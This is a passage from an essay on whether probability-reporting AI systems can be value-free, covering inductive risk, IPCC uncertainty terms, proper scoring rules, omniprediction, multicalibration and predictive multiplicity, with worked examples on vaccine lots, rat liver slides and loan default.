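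Jeffrey's method can also be applied to the individual slides. Instead of classifying each slide, the panel could report the share of its seven members who voted for malignancy. If the 10 borderline slides each got four votes, majority rule would count 10 tumours, while adding up the vote shares would give about 5.7. If each got three votes, majority rule would count none and the vote shares would add up to about 4.3. One pathologist changing her mind about those slides could therefore change the official count by 10, but the sum of vote shares by only about 1.4. Vote shares preserve doubt that majority rule discards, although they are not exactly probabilities, since seven people with the same training can share a mistake.

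Both replies work only if someone keeps the borderline cases separate. If a published table gives only "20 tumours", no later calculation can recover the range. Someone also has to decide which slides count as borderline, though a mistake in that decision will usually do less damage than misclassifying all the borderline slides.

Agreement on the slides would not settle what dioxin does at low doses. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has a safe dose, but cancer researchers assume that radiation has none, because a single damaged cell can start a tumour. Douglas explains that dioxin appears to promote the growth of cancers without causing the original mutations, so it is unclear which assumption fits. In the Kociba study, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, but groups of 50 rats were too small to detect a 1% increase.

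A simplified calculation shows how weak such evidence is. If the low dose gives each rat a 1% chance of a tumour, and we ignore the tumours that rats develop anyway, the chance that all 50 rats escape is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Seeing no tumours is therefore 0.61 times as probable if the dose is harmful in this way as if it is safe. A toxicologist who began with a 50% probability of harm should lower it to 38%, and one who began with 10% should lower it to 6%. Their estimates still differ mainly because they started with different probabilities. A bigger study would narrow the gap, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats costs roughly $3 million, and deciding how much to spend requires judging how much the answer is worth.

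### Climate models and hedged claims

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made a similar argument about climate models in 2010, and Winsberg later developed it. Researchers have built these models over decades, adding oceans, ice and clouds, and at every stage they have had to choose what to represent well. If they cared more about global temperature than about regional rainfall, the models will tend to be better at predicting temperature. Scientists then estimate how uncertain a prediction is partly by comparing models with one another, so those earlier priorities affect the probabilities they report. Nobody can list all these choices and remove their effects, because there are too many and they are too deeply embedded in the models.

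This is a good argument that the probabilities depend on what people once cared about, but a weaker one that they are skewed. If modellers neglected rainfall, an honest forecast for a farmer who depends on rain will be vaguer. That serves her poorly, and is perhaps unfair to her, but it does not misreport the evidence. The neglect distorts the probability only if scientists also fail to notice how little they know about rainfall.

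The philosopher Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that the argument exaggerates the influence of social values. Modellers often make choices for mundane reasons, such as what their computers can run, and scientists seldom know enough to justify a precise figure. Dressel's *Inductive risk* quotes Parker's point that one would have to know a lot to defend a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. If scientists instead report "between 0.3 and 0.4", a small influence from old priorities may not change the report. Parker did not claim that this removes all the influence, and a different model could still have changed the ends of the range.

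In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz went further, proposing that scientists weaken their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance lets authors make a weaker claim when they cannot support a strong one. Experts who cannot agree on a probability can give just a range of possible values, or an order of magnitude if they cannot agree on a range. On this view Jeffrey was too narrow in asking for probabilities, which are only one way of being open about uncertainty.

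However, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) point out in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that the demand for reliable claims conflicts with the demand for informative ones. "The sea here will rise by between 20 centimetres and 2 metres" may be beyond reasonable doubt, but it is of little use to an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall. Somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up to reduce the risk of error. They argue that comparing more models does not avoid such decisions, because somebody has to choose which models to compare and how many.

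Their objection is strongest when a scientist can make only one claim. If she can make several, she can give the engineer the wide range and then narrower ones, with her confidence in each. Software can easily do this for any number of ranges. But the engineer may not read them all, so whoever chooses which range goes at the top of the page still affects what he does.

### Rounding to a coarse scale

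In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. An adviser usually cannot report her beliefs exactly as she holds them. She has to convert them to the form policymakers use, which may be much coarser, and choosing how to convert them can require a value judgement.

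The IPCC's 2010 guidance for authors, for example, reserves "virtually certain" for probabilities of at least 99%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "likely" for at least 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

Suppose the vaccine laboratory had to use these terms. One lot has a 0.0005 probability of contamination and another has 0.009, and the laboratory can truthfully call contamination "exceptionally unlikely" in both. The physician's threshold of 0.001 lies between them. With the losses measured in wasted clean lots, as before, her position is this:

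| Probability of contamination | IPCC term | Expected cost of using | Expected cost of discarding | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.50 | 1.00 | Use |
| 0.009 | Exceptionally unlikely | 8.99 | 0.99 | Discard |

The term gives her no way of telling the lots apart. The laboratory could warn her by calling contamination of the second lot "very unlikely", which is also true because the ranges overlap. But then it would have chosen between two true descriptions because of what might happen to the children, and this is just the kind of judgement that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the physician. (How people understand such terms is a further problem, which experiments have studied.)

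The obvious reply is to report the number itself, since Jeffrey never asked anyone to use a coarse scale and a machine can output 0.0005 as easily as "exceptionally unlikely". This reply mostly succeeds for a probability-only AI, but it fails if the surrounding software rounds the number. A screen that shows whole percentages will show 0% for both 0.0005 and 0.004, which makes the figures useless to the physician, even though whoever chose that format never considered vaccines.

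Steele's argument is harder to avoid when the beliefs are imprecise. A panel of human experts may be able to say only that an outcome is "likely", and reporting 0.71 would then be false precision. A machine can always output a number, but its evidence may not support one.

### Uncertainty about the probability

The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose argument Hicks and colleagues take up, objects that people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate and need not obey the rules of probability. David Frank also objects to Jeffrey's proposal because probabilities can themselves be uncertain. If the laboratory is unsure whether 1% is the right figure, it seems to need a further judgement about whether 1% is good enough to report.

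Often it needs only more arithmetic. Suppose the laboratory is unsure whether its test kit works. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the kit is sound, in which case the probability of contamination is 0.0005, and a 50% chance that the kit is faulty, in which case the probability is 0.0195. The overall probability is the average of the two:

0.5 × 0.0005 + 0.5 × 0.0195 = 0.01

If the physician and the veterinarian have to decide today, they need only the probability of 0.01. The uncertainty about the kit matters only if they can wait while the laboratory checks it. Without a check, the physician discards the lot, at an expected loss of 0.99. With a check, the kit is equally likely to prove sound or faulty. If it is sound, she uses the lot, at an expected loss of 0.50. If it is faulty, she discards the lot, at an expected loss of 0.98. Her average loss falls to 0.74, so the check is worth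 about a quarter of one lot to her. It is worth nothing to the veterinarian, because he would use the lot whatever the check showed.

So the laboratory has a reason to report how its 0.01 breaks down, and the users can decide whether they want the check. Anyone who reports a probability to users can therefore report the uncertainty about it too.

This works only if the laboratory can say how likely the kit is to be faulty. If it can't, it has to report a range, from 0.0005 to 0.0195, which is enough for the veterinarian but not for the physician. Someone also has to decide how wide the range should be. Hicks and colleagues observe that there are indefinitely many possible sources of error, and that an analyst who considers more of them will tend to be less precise. They regard this as the same trade-off as the original one, between saying something useful and avoiding mistakes.

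Uygun Tunç and Tunç think scientists can handle most of this without social values. Scientists can use statistics to deal with random error, and control groups, blinding and replication to deal with systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that nobody can hold scientists responsible for errors whose sources are still unknown. That is fair about blame, but it doesn't help the laboratory decide how wide to make its range. A track record would help more. If the true value has fallen outside the laboratory's past ranges more often than the laboratory expected, it can widen the next one, and that correction is purely epistemic. Where there is no track record, as with human extinction, the width depends largely on temperament.

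### A reasoner without practical limits

Most of these difficulties arise because people have too little time, data or computing power. But Rudner said his description applied even to the perfect scientist. Dressel tests that claim by imagining an ideal Bayesian, an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. To make a scientific decision, such as whether to use a certain model, the agent needs a threshold for how probable it must be that the model will lead to true results.

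Dressel calculates the threshold from four outcomes: using a good model, using a bad one, rejecting a good one and rejecting a bad one. Let A be how much better it is to reject a bad model than to use it, and B how much better it is to use a good model than to reject it. Then:

threshold = A / (A + B)

Each outcome has consequences for science and for the rest of the world. Dressel gives the scientific consequences a weight T and the others a weight 1 − T, so a value-free agent sets T to 1. Suppose that for science A is 1 and B is 3, and that for the rest of the world A is 9 and B is 1. With T at 1, the threshold is 1/4. With T at 0.5, A becomes 5 and B becomes 2, so the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent who gives the model a 60% chance of leading to true results would use it if T is 1 but reject it if T is 0.5.

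Dressel concludes that the agent does not have to use ethical values, because it can set T to 1. He then considers whether the probability itself might depend on them. For example, the probability that a climate model will correctly estimate "impacts" depends on what counts as an impact, which depends on what people think is worth protecting. Dressel answers that once someone has settled what the word means, the agent can work out the probability without any further value judgement.

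Dressel argues that the agent should not always ignore the rest of the world. If the model's chance is exactly 25%, using it and rejecting it are equally good for science. In that case, he says, the agent should consider the other consequences and reject the model, because choosing at random would risk harm for no scientific gain. He thinks such ties are more common than they seem, especially in young fields and wherever probabilities come as ranges. He concludes that Rudner's argument fails for the perfect scientist when one option is clearly better for science, though he allows that ethics may sometimes override science in practice.

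An ideal reasoner that only reports probabilities does not even need to break ties, because it does not have to choose between models. If two models are equally probable and one gives a 2% chance of flooding while the other gives 6%, it can report 4%. It could likewise give each rat slide a probability of showing cancer, with no need to round. Ethical values could still enter through the wording of the question and the prior. Dressel's result shows that an ideal reasoner needs no further ethical values once it has a prior, but it cannot show that the prior itself would be free of them, because his agent already has its probabilities when it starts to deliberate.

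That result gives Jeffrey's view substantial support, but no actual machine is an ideal Bayesian. Real systems learn from limited data that people have already sorted, and even a perfectly accurate training objective may leave several equally accurate models to choose from.

### Whose judgement a machine's probability carries

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on the 1990 reading of the rat livers, using only the labels "tumour" and "no tumour" and not the panel's votes. When the classifier gives a new slide a 90% probability of "tumour", that means roughly that a panel like the one in 1990 would probably have cast at least four votes for "tumour". If the panel leaned towards "no tumour" in doubtful cases, the classifier will too. The disinterest claim is true of the classifier, because it has no stake in how strictly governments regulate dioxin, but the independence claim may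 still be false.

Magnus gives examples of people who rely on trade-offs they did not make. A student uses the 5% significance level because a teacher told her to. A physicist orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue without knowing why its designers built it as they did. The user of a proprietary algorithm may be unable to find out what errors it tends to make. Magnus suggests that the results may reflect the values of an institution, or of people who settled on a convention long ago. It would be odd to say that they reflect the values of the student, the physicist or the user. He borrows the term "value inertia" from Per Wikman-Svahn for the way an established practice carries old values forward, sometimes exposing people to risks they would reject if they knew about them.

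Some trade-offs may reflect nobody's values. Magnus imagines an engineer on a deadline who ships whatever works, and a marketing department that then assures customers the product is unbiased. The engineer shipped it because she ran out of time, without judging whether it struck the right balance between missed cancers and needless regulation.

In such cases it is misleading to say that the machine makes a value judgement, and nearly as misleading to say that its builders made one. But the lack of a judgement does not excuse the errors, which still affect particular people. Rudner complained about scientists who set their standards of evidence out of habit. Training a system on the results of such habits can spread them much further than any one laboratory could.

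One remedy is to publish the choices so that users can take them into account. Dressel doubts that this gives users much freedom, because they can rarely work out what a study would have found with a different model. Consulting the people affected before making the choices gives them more say, but it is slow, and no citizens' panel could consider every technical choice in a study. Hicks and colleagues want institutions to take on part of the work, as they have for research on human subjects. There, training, guidelines and review boards help scientists apply a principle that would be hard to apply alone.

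Software has one advantage over a published study here because its owners can run it again. If a company has kept the pathologists' individual votes, it can retrain the liver classifier with a threshold of two votes instead of four and show regulators how the probabilities change. Doing the same for a large language model would be very expensive, and its developers may have no record of who sorted most of the text or why.

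### Stakes and the evidence behind a number

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) apply moral encroachment to AI. This is the view that moral considerations can affect whether someone ought to hold a belief. In the version they favour, a belief requires more evidence when the stakes are higher, and they extend this to probabilistic beliefs. For example, an AI system might need only a review of symptoms before it says that a patient has a 75% chance of flu, but several further tests before it says that a patient has a 75% chance of terminal cancer.

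A probability of 75% means the same thing for any disease, but two estimates of 75% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If 3 out of 4 similar patients had the disease, the estimate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if 300 out of 400 had it. In Ma and Valton's illustration, the extra tests for cancer narrow the spread around the estimate but leave it at 75%, though Ma and Valton note that in reality the estimate would probably move as well.

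The proposal is sensible advice about when to order more tests, and it agrees with the calculation about the faulty kit. It is harder to accept as a rule about when a machine may state a probability. A physician who is told "75%, on the basis of one blood test" can order a biopsy. If the machine withholds the figure because one test is too little evidence for such a grave diagnosis, she may not know that she should order one.

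Under the rule, the machine would also need information about how its answer will be used. Ma and Valton accept this, and would demand much stronger evidence from an algorithm that treats patients by itself than from one that only assists doctors. A manufacturer can follow that advice if it sells a device for a single purpose, but the developers of a general model, like Jeffrey's laboratory, cannot because they don't know all the ways their results will be used.

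Ma and Valton leave open exactly how stakes should affect a belief, and mention a rival view on which practical considerations change the degree of belief itself. Adopting that view would undo Jeffrey's division of labour. Suppose the vaccine laboratory raises its figure from 0.01 to 0.06 because children might be harmed. The physician would have discarded the lot anyway, so the change doesn't help her. The veterinarian now discards a lot he should have used, and other users who have already allowed for the harm in their own thresholds will count it twice.

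## What mathematics says about training a neutral predictor

Developers train a predictor by grading its answers and adjusting it until the grades improve. They need a grading scheme before they can train it, so they cannot leave that choice to users the way Jeffrey's laboratory could leave the threshold to the physician and the veterinarian. If every scheme favours some users over others, value judgements may get into the probabilities before anybody receives them.

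### Grading a probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and log loss. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Let q be the probability that a forecaster states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

Brier score = (y − q)²

log loss = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

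A forecaster who says 70% for rain gets a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. In general, if she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

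Proper rules therefore protect against one kind of value judgement. As long as the forecast does not affect the event, a system trained on a proper rule cannot improve its expected score by raising its reported probability of contamination because children might get the vaccine, or by lowering it because the manufacturer is short of money.

But the rules penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.02 and another gave it 0.001. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.960 and 0.998, but their log losses are 3.9 and 6.9. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

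### The thresholds inside a scoring rule

This difference has an exact interpretation in terms of the people who use forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a weighted average of many yes-or-no decision problems, each with a different threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit Mark Schervish with recognising this in 1989 and trace the mathematics to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues.

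A user with threshold c acts when the stated probability is at least c. As the vaccine example showed, c depends only on the ratio between the loss from a needless action and the loss from a missed case. We can therefore rescale the two losses to add to 1, so that a needless action has a loss of c and a missed case has a loss of 1 − c. These losses are 0.001 and 0.999 for the physician, and 0.05 and 0.95 for the veterinarian.

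Now imagine that users with every possible threshold receive the same forecast q. If the event does not happen, everyone whose threshold was q or lower has acted needlessly and loses c. If it does happen, everyone whose threshold was above q has failed to act and loses 1 − c. Give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the losses:

penalty if the event does not happen = ∫ c × w(c) dc, from 0 to q

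penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from q to 1

If w(c) is 2 for every threshold, the integrals are q² and (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. If w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which is log loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the first case and leaves the second as an exercise. Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule has such a set of weights, apart from technical exceptions that do not matter in practice.

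The Brier score thus gives all thresholds equal weight, so those below 0.01 together receive 1% of the total. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 21 at the veterinarian's threshold and about 1,000 at the physician's.

Whether the Brier score counts as neutral depends on how we scale the costs, because no set of weights is equal on every scale. If we measure everyone's losses in wasted clean lots, the Brier weight becomes 2c, and the physician's losses count for a fiftieth as much as the veterinarian's. The log loss weight becomes 1/(1 − c), which is nearly the same for both.

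Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, evaluates predictions only at a threshold of one half. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this gives wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release equal weight. They had a language model identify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half the papers. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

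### Two models and two rankings

A predictor that always states the true probability has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, but the ranking of imperfect predictors can depend on which rule is used.

Suppose a clinic sees two equally large groups of patients, and the true risk of a disease is 0.02 in one and 0.5 in the other. Model A badly understates the risk in the low-risk group and is right about the high-risk group. Model B is right about the low-risk group and somewhat understates the risk in the high-risk group. The table gives each model's excess loss, which is the difference between its expected penalty and a perfect predictor's.

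| Group | True risk | A says | B says | Excess Brier, A | Excess Brier, B | Excess log loss, A | Excess log loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| High-risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Mean | | | | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The excess Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the true probability p. The excess log loss is p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For model A in the low-risk group, this is 0.02 × ln(20) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.999), or 0.060 − 0.019, which is 0.041.

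Model A is better than model B by a factor of more than 25 on the Brier score, but worse by a factor of two on log loss.

An error in a probability changes a decision only if the user's threshold lies between the stated figure and the true one. Model A therefore misleads people with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.02. A doctor who orders a cheap scan for any patient with a risk of at least 1% would scan nobody in the low-risk group if she relied on model A, although she should scan all of them. Model B misleads people with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation only if the risk of disease is at least 45% would wrongly turn away the whole high-risk group if he relied on model B. A doctor with a threshold of 10% makes the right decisions with either model.

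To choose between the models, we have to decide whether the missed scans matter more than the missed operations. More data about the patients would not settle this, since we already know both true risks. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) observes that different proper rules quite often rank forecasts differently in practice, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one rule over the others.

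Some medical statisticians make the choice openly. In 2017 Assel and colleagues objected that the Brier score counts thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. On that range models A and B tie, because neither misleads anyone. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes giving more weight to the thresholds that matter most clinically. This is a value judgement about patients, and these statisticians know they are making it. More often, developers choose squared error or log loss largely because they are easy to differentiate, which makes training practical.

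This weakens Jeffrey's position less than it may seem. The choice of rule does not matter if a predictor's only fault is a lack of information. If a model could not tell the two groups of patients apart, the best answer under every proper rule would be their average risk, 0.26. The choice matters when a model cannot capture the pattern in the information it does have, or has seen too few cases to learn it. Better models and more data should reduce the effect of the choice, though probably more slowly for very small probabilities.

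### One predictor for many users

Even if no single scoring rule treats all users alike, one predictor might still serve them all well. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues gave this hope a precise form in 2022 and called it omniprediction. A loss function is a rule that assigns a cost to each combination of action and outcome, so the physician and the veterinarian have different ones. An omnipredictor has to serve every loss function in a chosen family. In words, the guarantee that Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, state is that, for every loss function in the family:

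average loss from acting on the predictor ≤ average loss from the best rule in the comparison class + ε

Acting on the predictor means taking the action that would have the lowest expected loss if its probabilities were right. The comparison class is a chosen set of rival rules, and ε is a small allowance for error. The best rival may be a different rule for each loss function. So the physician and the veterinarian each do almost as well as if the laboratory had picked the best rule in the class for their loss function alone, and the laboratory does not need to know either loss function. This result is the best formal support for Jeffrey's division of labour.

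Most known methods of building an omnipredictor rely on multicalibration or something close to it. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 lots of vaccine, half on an old production line and half on a new one, and 40 lots are contaminated, all from the old line. A predictor that gives every lot a 4% chance of contamination is calibrated overall, but it leads both users to decide badly. The veterinarian, whose threshold is 5%, uses every lot, and the 40 contaminated ones are as bad for him as 760 wasted ones. The physician discards every lot, including 960 clean ones. Both would do better to discard only the lots from the old line, which would waste 460 clean lots but avoid using any contaminated ones.

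If the predictor has to be calibrated on each line separately, it must report 8% for the old line and 0% for the new one. Both users then discard the old line's lots and use the new line's, and each loses only 460.

The same reasoning applies to any rival rule. If the predictor is calibrated on the lots to which it gives 8% and for which the rival recommends "use", then 8% of those lots are contaminated, so the best action for an 8% risk leads to no more loss than using them. The same is true for every other combination of stated probability and recommendation, so the rival cannot do better overall. This result does not depend on how large the loss from contamination is, so it holds for both users.

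Checking every possible user is also unnecessary. A predictor that reports only whole percentages can give 101 figures, and thresholds can divide them into "act" and "do not act" in only 102 ways. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses this fact for any finite set of possible predictions.

Someone must still choose the groups and the comparison class. If the contamination came from the night shift, and neither the groups nor the rival rules accounted for shifts, the guarantee would not help. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) describes the general method, which is to start with a set of loss functions and decision rules, construct tests from them, and train the predictor to pass those tests. The guarantee covers only what went into the tests. Adding groups also takes more data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction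 for Proper Losses* (2025) explains that checking a figure of 8% requires many cases that received that figure, and every extra group divides those cases further.

The basic guarantee also covers only the average over everyone, so a small group could do badly while the average stayed good. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to losses within overlapping subgroups, though someone must again decide which subgroups to include.

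The allowance ε can hide a further choice. If costs are scaled to add up to 1, an ε of 0.001 hardly matters to a user whose threshold is one half, but for the physician it is as bad as wasting one clean lot for every lot she handles. So an allowance that is nominally the same for everyone is least useful to the people who need accurate small probabilities.

### Good decisions from false probabilities

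One might expect an omnipredictor's probabilities to be roughly true. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that they need not even be right on average.

A simplified version of their construction shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all lots are contaminated, in a pattern so complicated that no rule in the comparison class does better than treating every lot as a 50% risk. A second predictor assigns 100% to every contaminated lot and 50% to every clean one. A user with any threshold does at least as well with this predictor as with a flat 50%, because the two differ only on the contaminated lots, where the predictor is right. It is therefore an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 75% although only half the lots are contaminated, and none of the lots to which it assigns 50% are contaminated.

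Nobody would build this predictor on purpose, because that would require knowing the hidden pattern. But the example matters for Jeffrey because his physician doesn't only compare a probability with her threshold. She may also use it to work out how much she stands to lose and whether another test is worth paying for. A false 50% is harmful for those purposes even if her choice is no worse than it would be under the rival rules.

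A stronger guarantee, called loss outcome indistinguishability, comes closer to what a user needs. She can calculate from the predictor's probabilities how much better her decision rule should do than each rival rule, and the guarantee requires that this roughly match the advantage she actually gets. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this requires both a form of calibration and a form of accuracy within groups. Jeffrey's proposal needs probabilities that meet this standard, which is harder to meet than plain omniprediction.

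### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Guarantees about averages leave a lot of room for disagreement about individuals. Suppose a bank has records of 400 borrowers, and the numbers who defaulted are:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Older | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

One model predicts loan default from income alone, giving people with low incomes a 30% chance of default and people with high incomes 10%. Another uses only age, giving younger people 30% and older people 10%. Both models are calibrated and have the same Brier score. But for an older borrower with a low income, the first model gives a 30% chance of default and the second gives 10%. A bank that refuses loans when the predicted chance of default is above 20% will reject or accept her depending on which model it uses.

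Models that are about equally accurate can give very different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) cites results on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which near-optimal models of the same type, with the same inputs and loss function, commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points about the same person. Höltgen and Williamson also trained their own models on US census data to predict income in the four largest states, some on data from 2017 alone and others on data from 2014 to 2017. For their well-tuned models, the choice of training years changed about 10% of the predictions for 2018 by at least 10%, but hardly changed overall accuracy.

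Averaging the models sometimes helps. In the bank's case, the average of the two gives the older borrower with a low income 20%, which matches the records for people like her, and it halves the excess Brier loss. Under both the Brier score and log loss, an average of equally good models never does worse than they do, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to average them rather than choose one. But the average can be badly calibrated. It gives 30% to the younger borrowers with low incomes, 40% of whom defaulted.

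Using both income and age would be better still. The bank could also add occupation, postcode and years in the current job, but each added detail leaves fewer past borrowers who match any one applicant. Höltgen and Williamson imagine a very favourable profile that only three people in the records share, two of whom defaulted for whatever reason. Few lenders would conclude that the next applicant with that profile has a 67% chance of default.

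### Whether a person has a true probability

Höltgen and Williamson doubt that true probabilities exist, at least in predictions about people. If each borrower had a true probability of default, the disagreement between models would be a practical problem that better methods might solve. But the rate of default among people similar to a borrower depends on which attributes we count and which years we include, and if we count enough attributes, the borrower is the only member of the group. They add that even if some physical events are truly random, nobody could calculate the resulting probability for a borrower, so a model could not be approximating it.

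*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) extends this to all probabilities. Höltgen argues that each one comes from a prediction method, which simplifies the situation into a description and then turns the description into a number. His example is the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Another doctor might have described her differently and arrived at another figure.

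Some probabilities are still more useful than others. Höltgen shows that probabilities are useful when they add up correctly over cases with the same stakes. If the veterinarian's forecasts for 1,000 lots add up to 40, and 40 lots turn out to be contaminated, he can correctly predict his total loss from using all 1,000 without knowing which ones are contaminated. So Jeffrey's users can benefit from probabilities even if there is no true probability for any single lot.

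A borrower is in a different position from the veterinarian. The bank can get its total right with either of its two models, but she needs one loan, and whether she gets it depends on which model the bank uses. Höltgen and Williamson say that a low average loss mainly benefits the decision-maker and the population as a whole. The decision is harder to justify to the individual if the bank cannot say that it has estimated her own, objective risk.

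They also direct this criticism at omniprediction and multicalibration. The theory usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution that we could sample indefinitely. But borrowers in 2018 are different people from borrowers in 2014, in a different economy. The guarantees hold for the future only to the extent that it resembles the data, and whether it does is an empirical question that the theorems leave open.

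### From underdetermination to values

Some philosophers think that choices like these make machine learning value-laden in principle. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, starts from underdetermination: any finite set of data is compatible with many conclusions. A learning system therefore needs assumptions that go beyond the data, such as a preference for simple patterns. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that these assumptions can be purely epistemic. Johnson, building on Helen Longino's work, argues that nobody can separate epistemic values from social ones, because the choice between standards such as simplicity and novelty depends on social aims and circumstances.

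One of Johnson's examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism, and twenty years later it emerged that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. Johnson argues that by preferring simplicity, the researchers implicitly treated the male body as the standard.

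The example shows that an assumption that looks harmless can harm some people more than others. It is less convincing as an argument against separating the two kinds of value, because someone who cared only about the truth would also have objected to a model that was wrong about half the population. Social values may still explain why nobody objected for so long.

Johnson also considers Jeffrey's reply, and answers that most machine learning programs classify people as well as assigning probabilities. That is true, but it does not apply to an AI that reports only probabilities. She adds that her argument about assumptions would still apply to the methods that produce the probabilities. Her example is the loss function, which ideally reflects how bad a wrong prediction would be, and people's values help determine what counts as bad.

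Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, considers a bank that trains a program to accept or reject credit applications. The training data do not determine how bad it is to reject a reliable customer compared with accepting an unreliable one. Someone has to assign a weight to each error, and different weights produce different programs from the same data. Karaca concludes that modellers must make social value judgements while constructing the model, not only when someone decides whether to use it.

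Karaca's argument concerns programs that answer yes or no, and Jeffrey has a good reply for programs that output probabilities. If accepting an unreliable customer is four times as bad as rejecting a reliable one, a bank can train a model on a proper scoring rule without using that ratio, then reject anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. But if the model is imperfect, the bank will want it to be most accurate around 20%, and the choice of scoring rule affects whether it is. The consequences of error that Karaca describes can therefore still matter in training, though they matter less as the model improves.

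Karaca also concedes that measuring how well a model fits new data is purely epistemic, and says the same of the reasons for choosing one measure over another. The first point is right, because anyone who calculates model A's Brier score gets the same answer. The second is hard to accept, because changing the measure reverses the ranking of models A and B.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks underdetermination alone does not show that values are needed. Data alone never settle a conclusion, but the additional assumption may be a belief about the world. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms a certain kind of crystal, and infers that all samples of it do. She assumes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. That assumption goes beyond her data, but she holds it because she thinks it is true. If we follow Hume in doubting that any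 such assumption has an ultimate justification, ethical values will not supply one either.

Sterkenburg makes the same reply to Ravit Dotan, who uses the "no free lunch" theorems to argue for a role for values. These theorems show that every learning method does badly in some possible worlds. Sterkenburg thinks they make underdetermination more precise but do not show that values must settle what the evidence leaves open.

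Sterkenburg's main example is a 1989 program by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits from postcodes. They had an epistemic reason for the design of its network, which drew on what they knew about images, for instance that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in another. But they trained the network on squared error because their training method could not use a simple count of mistakes, and considerations of truth did not require that choice. Sterkenburg accepts that such choices are unavoidable but leaves open whether practical reasons, such as ease of computation, belong with ethical and social values.

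Sterkenburg seems right about the inference, and Johnson seems right about the loss function. Schervish's result supports Johnson's conclusion better than underdetermination does, because it shows which users each scoring rule favours, while underdetermination shows only that something besides the data helped determine the outcome.

### Reasons and effects

Sterkenburg adopts the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the reason for a choice and its effects. A developer who picks log loss because it is easy to differentiate has a practical reason, but her choice still helps the doctor ordering scans more than the surgeon. Another developer might pick log loss for an ethical reason, because she worries about rare disasters, and could end up with an identical model.

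| Choice | Reason that concerns only the truth | Where ethics can enter |
|---|---|---|
| A proper rule over an improper one | It rewards stating one's real probability | Hardly anywhere |
| One proper rule over another | Rarely decisive | Whose thresholds the model serves best |
| Groups and comparison class | They include patterns the predictor may miss | Whose errors are worth the cost of checking |
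| Inputs | They improve the predictions | Whether it is acceptable to judge people by them |
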